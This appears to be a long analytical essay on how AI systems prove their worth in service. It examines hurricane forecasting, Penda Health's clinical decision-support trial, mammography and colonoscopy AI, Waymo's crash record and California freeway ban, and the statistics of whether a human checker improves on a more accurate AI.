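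### Why the proof came so quickly

Anyone can check a five-day forecast within five days by seeing where the storm went. The forecasters and the model predict the same storms, so the center doesn't need to randomize cases to keep one side from getting the easier ones. Its forecasters made 538 forecasts in the two ocean basins in 2025, and comparing the AI's errors with theirs took very little effort.

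Using the model is also fairly low-risk, because a person still issues the forecast. If the model does badly, forecasters can give it less weight six hours later. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center added the model to some of its consensus aids, which blend several models, in 2026. The wait therefore meant that forecasters relied on the AI less than they should have for perhaps one season.

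Forecasters adopted the model because of its record, much as patients accept a doctor, even though they didn't understand how it works. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable".

Average error doesn't measure how steady a forecast is, which matters to people who have to evacuate. The model's forecasts can jump from one run to the next, as they did for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, although its errors for that storm were much smaller than the official ones. Lowry explains that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a prediction that changes every six hours. A 30% smaller error therefore doesn't prove that the center should publish the model's forecast unchanged.

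There is also less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts of the same storm tend to go wrong together. The five-day Atlantic comparison for 2025 uses 59 forecasts of only a few long-lived storms, which is why the second season matters.

The center also has a stake in the comparison. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is the most skilful, "surpassing any individual model forecast". For storm tracks in 2025, this is wrong at most ranges, according to the center's own report, though he may have had a longer period in mind. The center publishes its forecast errors, so readers can check his claim.

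### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who work independently, rather like nurse practitioners. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to read the officer's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. The officer decides whether to act on a warning.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians using an AI decision support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All of these clinicians who answered a survey said the tool improved the care they gave.

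A randomized trial then measured what happened to patients, as Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers, not the patients, to work with or without the tool. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

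Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, blinded reviewers found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, epocrates reports. They also judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, and no serious adverse event was linked to the tool.

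AI Consult improved clinicians' decisions, but the trial couldn't show that this helped patients. One possible reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better within two weeks even if the clinician makes a mistake. Another is that some benefits take longer to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a baby whose heart defect a clinical officer caught thanks to the tool. A missed heart defect might not count as a treatment failure within 14 days.

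The trial was also too small to show whether treatment failures rose or fell. Each group had roughly 100 failures. If the groups were about equal in size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 15% fewer failures to 45% more, and the range is even wider because each officer saw many patients. Reliably detecting a 16% reduction would take at least 55,000 patients.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe. The review of the alerts supports this, but the treatment failure figures add little because they would not meet the 20% margin that the Swedish researchers used. Penda would have to switch the tool off if it had to prove that patients do better, but not if it only had to show better decisions and no sign of serious harm. The second standard seems reasonable for a tool that clinicians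 can ignore, as long as Penda keeps counting treatment failures.

### How often a test advantage survives

Sánchez reviewed studies of doctors working with AI and found that the AI helped with narrow detection tasks. In a trial with 685 patients, software that points out growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, which can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A second trial, with 1,058 patients, found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer, and in the first the gain was mostly in small adenomas.

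For open-ended diagnosis, Sánchez found only one randomized trial, the one in which doctors gained almost nothing from using GPT-4. He looked only at studies of physicians, so a study of Penda's clinical officers would not have qualified. He concludes that a benefit "cannot be inferred from model accuracy alone".

His review doesn't show how often an advantage in testing holds up in trials and in service. He worked alone and chose studies for their relevance, so its successes and failures are not a representative sample. Systematic reviewers also have few trials to count. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which covers publications from 2015 to 2025, found only three randomized or paired prospective trials that compared AI-supported reading with standard reading.

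All three trials were favourable. Besides MASAI, one found at least about as many cancers when AI replaced one of two radiologists, and in a Korean study detection rose by 13.8%. The review calculates an average improvement of 13% but advises against using that figure because the trials addressed different questions. In mammography, at least, the advantage of newer AI seems to hold up fairly reliably in trials.

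### What made the burden possible to meet

| | Mammography AI | Hurricane model | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Two radiologists | Official forecasts | Clinical officers without the tool |
| Outcome | Cancers | Position and strength of storms | Treatment failure, judged by experts |
| Longest wait for an outcome | Two years | Five days | 14 days |
| First case to published result | 4 years 9 months | About 9 months | About 15 months |

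Each system was compared with what people would actually have got without the AI. Each was also judged by what happened after it gave its answer, so it couldn't score well just by agreeing with the experts who had labelled its test cases.

The AI Consult trial had a good design and a short wait, but too few treatments failed for it to show whether the tool prevented failures. Interval cancers were also rare in the Swedish trial, but it got a usable answer because it was large and had to prove only non-inferiority. The hurricane center can measure the error of every forecast, so it did not have this problem.

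The center could also test the AI with little extra work because it had been scoring its own forecasters for decades. Most hospitals couldn't do the same with a triage model because they don't know how often their nurses are wrong. A hospital that started recording those errors now would have a baseline before anyone offered it a model, and the record would be useful even if it never bought one.

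Much of the proof also came from organizations that weren't selling the systems. Swedish cancer charities and the government paid for MASAI, and a public agency scored Google's forecasts. This made the results more credible, but they don't show that developers could have met the burden of proof by themselves. A small company with an equally good system and no public partner might never be able to prove how well its system works.

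## Self-driving cars: a better crash record and a freeway ban

Waymo has much more evidence from ordinary use than most makers of medical AI. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company publishes its mileage and crashes. But in November California banned the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of incidents in construction zones. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in those incidents.

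### Two counts of Waymo's crashes

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers covering the same distance in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. The 95% figure is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

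In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, released *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Comparing self-driving cars' crashes with human drivers' was hard because, for most of the study period, self-driving car companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one.

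By that standard, driverless Waymos had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between July 2021 and December 2024. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas, with a range of 60% to 75% after allowing for chance.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% *higher* than the human rate, though IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts the difference at 4%. But Waymo had only two such crashes in Austin, so its true rate could have been anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 its cars had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes by Waymo's count. The San Francisco result is based on 25 crashes, so it is harder to dismiss, though the range is still wide (4% to 58% fewer).

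The study isn't fully independent of Waymo. No federal rule makes companies disclose their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own figures and couldn't calculate a rate for any other company.

### Choosing the human drivers

Both studies calculate the human crash rate by dividing police-reported crashes by estimated miles driven, but their rates are very different. The table shows injury crashes per million miles for human drivers.

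| | Insurance institute | Waymo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 5.3 |

About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, according to a federal estimate. Waymo includes these crashes in the human rate, which multiplies it by about 1.5 and explains the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Most of the remaining gap in San Francisco and Austin probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes per mile.

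Waymo's method seems reasonable, since a taxi in the middle of San Francisco doesn't face the same risks as a car in a quiet suburb. But it is Waymo's own adjustment, and it makes Waymo look better. With the institute's human crash rates, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 69% instead of 82%. Without that correction it would still be roughly 55%, though that comparison is unfair to Waymo because the company has to report even minor injuries.

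Some differences are harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has mileage figures by speed limit, so part of Waymo's advantage could come from driving on slower streets. Also, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Waymo has a good answer to that objection, because crashes in which an airbag inflated were also down by 82%, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

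Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the human average doesn't make a car "safe". Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, considers it only a starting point. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), he says companies that want to expand have to be "magnitudes safer". A 95% reduction leaves about a twentieth of the human rate, so Waymo arguably meets even that standard for serious crashes on city streets.

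### How many miles it takes to show fewer deaths

Suppose a fleet would have λ fatal crashes on average over some distance. If the crashes happen independently, the chance of having none is

*P*(no fatal crashes) = e^(−λ)

This falls to 5% when λ is about 3. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*.

A company would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars do better than the national rate of about one per 100 million miles. That figure is near the low end of the range in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), the calculation that Schneier cites.

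The human rate is higher on the kind of streets Waymo uses. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Counting every vehicle involved is the right comparison because Waymo counts its own vehicles. At that rate, Waymo would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, half of what it has driven.

The institute found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars up to December 2024, but there were at least two in 2025. In January a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the rider. Neither crash seems to have been Waymo's fault, but the human figure includes crashes regardless of fault, so these two have to count.

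| Fatal crashes so far | Highest plausible rate | Miles needed to show a lower rate than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 352 million |

Waymo counted three serious crashes up to June 2026, including any fatal ones, so its cars have probably been in two or three fatal crashes. (Waymo leaves a crash out of this count if it can't get the police report.) Human drivers would have been in about six over the same distance. This suggests that the cars prevent deaths, but 271 million miles isn't quite enough to show it at the usual level of confidence. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

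RAND's researchers expected the fleets of 2016 to need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles to prove their safety. That was too pessimistic for Waymo, given its lead and growth. Its cars have averaged about 12 million miles a month since the start of 2025. If their true rate of fatal crashes is a third of the human rate, Waymo will have about a 90% chance of proving that it is lower than the human rate by the time its cars reach 540 million miles, probably in 2028. But RAND was right about cars only 10% safer than human drivers. Proving that difference would take 24 billion miles, or more than 160 years at Waymo's recent pace.

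All this treats Waymo's software as a single driver, although the company keeps changing it. Reimer thinks these changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo replies that splitting the data by release would leave too few miles in each group. At 12 million miles a month, even the easiest test in the table takes 11 months. Waymo replaces its software far more often, so a regulator could never get proof about deaths for each release.

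RAND concluded that developers would need other ways to show safety. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful evidence, but the company ran the test itself, and a simulation can only include situations that someone thought to add.

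### The school bus fault

Miles driven on old software may be a poor guide to how safely new software will drive, as one Waymo release in 2025 shows. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, describes a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicts what other vehicles will do. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of buses. After the release, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

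The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo recorded the first incident on 22 September. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the police had issued 12 citations, but none of the cars had hit anyone.

So far this supports Slotkin's point that a company can correct its whole fleet at once. But on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents isn't public, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

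The update may still have helped. Waymo's cars had driven with the fault for only about two months before the company finished the update, and NHTSA had almost a year of incidents to count afterwards. If, for example, 40 of 100 incidents came before the update and 60 after, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to about five, even with a larger fleet. Without the total number of incidents and their dates, outsiders can't tell whether the update mostly worked.

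### The freeway ban

Waymo's safety record does not cover freeways. Waymo says it has driven only a limited number of miles on them and compares its crash rate with a human rate for surface streets only. Teoh and colleagues also left freeways out, because driverless Waymos didn't use them during the study period. The company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025.

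NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped freeway service again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and updated the software between 16 and 29 June. According to the recall report, it began returning to freeways on 25 June, though Sataua gives late July.

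The update didn't solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one, on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

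California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars had repeatedly entered zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere, though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

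Waymo's recalls over the past year look like this:

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Could drive onto flooded roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals |

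The May vehicle count comes from NHTSA's letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and the November counts come from Rivers. Each November recall seems to cover the entire fleet, an example of correlated error. At the end of November, the only remedy for the closed-lane fault was keeping the cars off freeways.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, but the recall over hand signals followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also notes two federal investigations of a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January, causing minor injuries. Driverless Waymos have also crashed on freeways in other circumstances. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) records one crash in Arizona, and another report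 on the same site records one in California with no reported injuries.

### Whether the ban was justified

Someone who puts the burden of proof on opponents could call the freeway ban a clear overreaction. The cars have a much better crash record than human drivers, and the state restricted them before anyone got hurt. Max More would allow a restriction only if the harm is both likely and severe.

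But 11 incidents without a collision are weak evidence of safety. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule (which is too rough for such a small number), the chance of a collision each time a car enters a closed lane could be as high as 24%. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year, so a 24% chance would mean about 24 collisions a year in places where people work on foot. The real number is probably much lower, since a car that fails to detect a row of cones may still detect a worker and brake. Still, the DMV could point to repeated incidents, the risk of serious injury, and an update that hadn't worked. It also restricted only freeway driving, and Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on other streets. I think the DMV met its burden of proof even by More's rules, or came close.

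The best objection to the ban is that the DMV's statement doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers, who also drive into construction zones. If people enter closed lanes more often per mile than Waymo's cars do, the ban could put construction workers at more risk. Before the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board did look at how often people pass stopped buses illegally.

Even so, a short freeway ban would do little harm. Suppose a tenth of Waymo's miles were on freeways, or about 1.2 million a month. At a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers covering that distance each month would have one about every seven years, so a ban of a few months would cause hardly any extra deaths even if Waymo's cars never crashed. Banning the cars from all roads would be much worse. By Waymo's figures, they avoid about 2.5 serious crashes a month on city streets, and most of those crashes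 would no longer be avoided if passengers went back to human drivers.

Supporters of driverless cars also have a selfish reason to accept the ban. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes led Uber and Cruise to shut down their driverless programmes. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's car dragged one in 2023. If a Waymo killed a construction worker, the public might also turn against driverless cars on city streets.

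People who would keep the burden on deployers can easily defend the ban. Waymo had no published safety record on freeways, and its record on city streets can't show how safe its cars are there. The DMV's order puts the burden on the deployer, as they want, by requiring Waymo to show that it has fixed the problem.

Their difficulty is deciding how much proof to demand. At 1.2 million freeway miles a month, driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash would take about 20 years, so a regulator who insisted on proof about deaths would in effect ban the cars permanently. Closed-lane incidents are much quicker to measure. At the rate of October and early November, Waymo would expect three incidents in 11 days of normal service, so 11 days without any would be decent evidence of improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen by 90% would take about 110 days. In practice it would take longer, because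 several cars can enter the same closure and roadworks come and go. The specialists can collect this evidence during the ban by recording every time they stop a car from entering a closed lane.

A burden of proof that varies with the stakes and the evidence fits California's decision best. The state withdrew permission to drive on freeways, left other roads alone, and said what would restore the permission, much like moving a medical tool back a stage. But the same approach presumably also supported letting Waymo return to freeways after the June update, and that return proved premature. A longer period with specialists behind the wheel might have revealed that the cars still entered closed lanes.

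This approach also depends on regulators finding out about such incidents. The federal reporting rule covers crashes, but not a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. David Harkey, the insurance institute's president, says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, by location. If companies also had to report when their cars entered closed lanes or passed school buses, regulators could detect a bad software update within weeks, and Waymo could show just as quickly that a new one had worked.

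## Whether a human check on a better machine needs its own proof

While California's freeway ban lasts, Waymo is testing its cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel who can take over. Many people want a similar human check on medical AI, with a person who reviews its output and can overrule it. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop".

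In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued the opposite in the medical journal JAMA. According to *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, once an AI working alone is consistently better than doctors working alone, it is also better than a doctor and an AI working together. A doctor checking the AI will then probably introduce more errors than they correct. If that is true, a hospital that insists on the check is choosing worse care, and it seems fair to ask the hospital for its evidence.

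Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that two of the co-authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The essay also appeals to chess, where by 2017 computers playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers. But unlike a chess computer, which has access to the whole board, a diagnostic model has only what somebody has recorded about the patient.

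### Adopting the better source's answer

The philosophical version of this argument is the track-record argument, which Lange takes from Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about patients correctly and a doctor answers 70%. If the doctor always adopts the AI's answer, she is right 90% of the time. If she follows her own judgement for a tenth of the patients, and picks those patients no better than at random, she is right 88% of the time. Philosophers call the view that the AI's answer should replace her own reasons "preemptionism".

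But the doctor may be able to pick those patients better than at random. Lange's first objection is that even a superior authority can miss something the other person knows. He thinks AI makes this worse, because a machine with an impressive record can seem infallible, and users may assume it has already considered what they know. For example, a nurse who saw a patient stagger might drop her suspicion of a stroke because the model's output didn't include one, although nobody had entered the staggering.

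His second objection is that people who have learned to trust a bad authority find it hard to reassess it, especially if that authority also influences what they read. This seems a bigger danger in politics than in diagnosis, where biopsies and returning patients regularly reveal mistakes.

Third, a doctor who relies on a machine's unexplained output instead of her own reasoning reaches a conclusion she doesn't understand. Language models do give reasons, although these may not be what produced the answer. But most patients would presumably prefer a correct diagnosis that nobody can explain to a wrong one with a good explanation, so this objection isn't enough by itself.

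Lange instead proposes a "total evidence" view, in which the user treats the AI's output as a weighty reason to add to her own. She defers by default, except in Lange's four situations: the domain is unproven, there are signs of bias or error, a reliable authority disagrees, or the AI may have missed evidence. He argues that this view supports human control without relying on moral values, because somebody has to notice when one of these situations arises. The view should also keep experts in practice.

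Lange seems right that a doctor shouldn't ignore relevant evidence just because the AI lacks it. But his case for human control works only if doctors can recognise the four situations. If they often see an exception where there isn't one, they will lose accuracy, as the track-record argument predicts. Lange also accepts that few current systems meet his conditions for deference, so the default applies to few of them.

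### When the doctor and the AI disagree

The philosophers Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis, under which a second doctor has to give an opinion if an AI contradicts the doctor in charge. *Agree to disagree* (Jongsma and Sand, 2022) sets out the reasoning behind the rule. A doctor who disagrees with a colleague has to justify her decision, and the two can compare their reasons. She can't compare reasons with an opaque AI, so she needs another human.

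Jongsma and Sand reply that agreement needs justifying too. The doctor and the AI may have reached the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and a doctor who treats the AI's answer as confirmation should be able to explain why. But if a second doctor also has to review the agreements, diagnosis will take more of doctors' time than it did before the hospital had the AI, which they see as a possible reason to reject the rule. They mention other remedies, such as making AI easier to interpret and training doctors to notice when its accuracy declines.

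The dispute partly depends on how often the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI is right about 90 of 100 patients and the doctor about 80, on a yes-or-no question:

| Out of 100 patients | Independent mistakes | Many shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 76 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 14 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 4 |
| Share of disputes the second doctor must get right to match the AI alone | 69% | 78% |

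If the doctor's and the machine's mistakes are independent, about 3% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they often make mistakes on the same patients, about 7% are wrong. This supports Jongsma and Sand's warning about agreement, although a second doctor would have to review 82 patients to find six mistakes.

The last row is a problem for Kempt and Nagel's rule. The first doctor was right in only 31% of the disputes if the mistakes are independent, and in 22% if many are shared. A second doctor with similar training would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so she could easily fall short of the 69% or 78% she needs. The rule would then make diagnosis less accurate than letting the AI decide. The rule is more likely to improve accuracy if the second doctor is a specialist or learns something new by examining the patient.

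### How good a checker has to be

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the checker corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils by overruling them. The check raises accuracy when

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*

or, rearranged, when

*c* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

| AI's accuracy | How many times likelier the checker must be to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one |
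|---|---|
| 67% (o1 at triage in Boston) | 2 |
| 83% (MAI-DxO in *Science*) | 5 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

A fairly ordinary doctor might manage a ratio of two. As the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes for her to find and more correct answers she could wrongly change, so her check is harder to justify unless the remaining mistakes are easy to recognise.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but some are worse than others. Suppose an AI is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, and five of those mistakes will be fatal. A human checker corrects 20 mistakes, including four of the fatal ones, but changes 45 right answers to wrong ones, none of them fatal. Accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%, but deaths fall from five to one. Hardly anyone would want to remove that check. Defenders of a human check can therefore admit that it lowers accuracy, as long as they have evidence that checkers catch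 the dangerous mistakes.

### What happens when people work with a better AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, using standard deviations to compare results across different tests. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

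In one of the experiments, people worked with an AI that was 73% accurate. They were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews but better at classifying pictures of birds.

| | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the bird pictures, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100. On the reviews, they changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

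In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, analyzed 420 papers on generative AI. They again found that people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is a reason to give doctors their own part of the work instead of having them repeat the AI's.

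Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so the case against checks rests on a small part of this research. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because it uses the better of two measured scores, which is partly due to luck.

#### Doctors with a chatbot

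Emanuel's side could also cite the trial in which GPT-4 alone far outscored doctors, including those using it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4. Doctors earned marks for listing plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, naming the most likely one and proposing next steps.

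This is weaker evidence against a human check than it looks, because the doctors weren't checking GPT-4's answers. They could ask it whatever they liked, and 14 of the 50 had used it at most once before the trial, while the researchers had carefully refined the instructions for GPT-4's solo attempts. The scoring also rewarded thorough lists of evidence, which a language model can write quickly. GPT-4's solo score comes from three attempts at six cases, and its true lead over the unaided doctors could have been from 2 to 30 percentage points.

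The trial shows that giving doctors access to an accurate chatbot doesn't make them as accurate as the chatbot. Bean's study found much the same for members of the public. Goh and colleagues warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight, because clinicians had selected and summarised the cases.

#### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing a human check. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history, in each combination. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet their average performance improved only when they saw the history, not when they saw the AI's predictions.

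The radiologists could use evidence the AI didn't have, as Lange's view requires, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray. Jongsma and Sand warn about this second mistake. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors.

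The study's AI used a 2019 algorithm that couldn't read the clinical history. A current model could, which would remove part of the radiologists' advantage. The answers counted as correct were only the pooled opinion of five experienced radiologists.

Other evidence is more favourable to teams. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* covers a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which doctors' input improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases, although the number of cases was limited. A review of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI can improve the performance of clinicians, especially junior ones, but that teams rarely get the full benefit of both the clinician and the AI.

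However, Sánchez describes studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and bad advice misled even doctors trained in using AI. That is worrying because a human check is mainly there to catch the AI's errors.

#### Evidence from ordinary use

Most of these experiments used written or stored cases, but the National Hurricane Center offers a comparison from real work. In 2025, its forecasters could see the DeepMind model's output and still predicted storm tracks less accurately than the model at most ranges. They accepted part of that gap to keep their forecasts steady, and they predicted the strength of eastern Pacific storms more accurately than the model did.

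In medicine, the main trials can't show whether a human check improves on the AI alone, because they had no group in which the AI worked alone. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI did well, but the AI might have done better or worse without them. A hospital that removed the radiologists would be using a system the trial didn't test, so it would also need evidence for that choice.

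Some developers have provided such evidence. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system screened 900 diabetic patients for eye disease without a specialist's review. The system caught 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, which met the FDA's targets. The trial shows that the system can work alone, but not how much a specialist would add.

### Whether checkers keep their skill

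A checker also has to stay good at the task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out growths during colonoscopies. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how well doctors who were used to it performed without it.

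Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards. The second group of patients was slightly younger and included more men, but the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, didn't change.

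A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
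|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after the AI. The two studies may be compatible, because the Norwegian one didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, and AI could make doctors worse at noticing only those. The Polish drop could instead have come from the heavier workload. Skill loss is a reasonable worry, but with one small study on each side, nobody has confirmed it yet.

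Even a modest loss of skill could make a human check harmful. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a checker corrects 40% of its mistakes but changes 4% of its right answers to wrong ones. She raises accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. If her skill declines until she corrects only 30% of the mistakes, she lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. So a hospital that has shown that its check works may need to show it again later.

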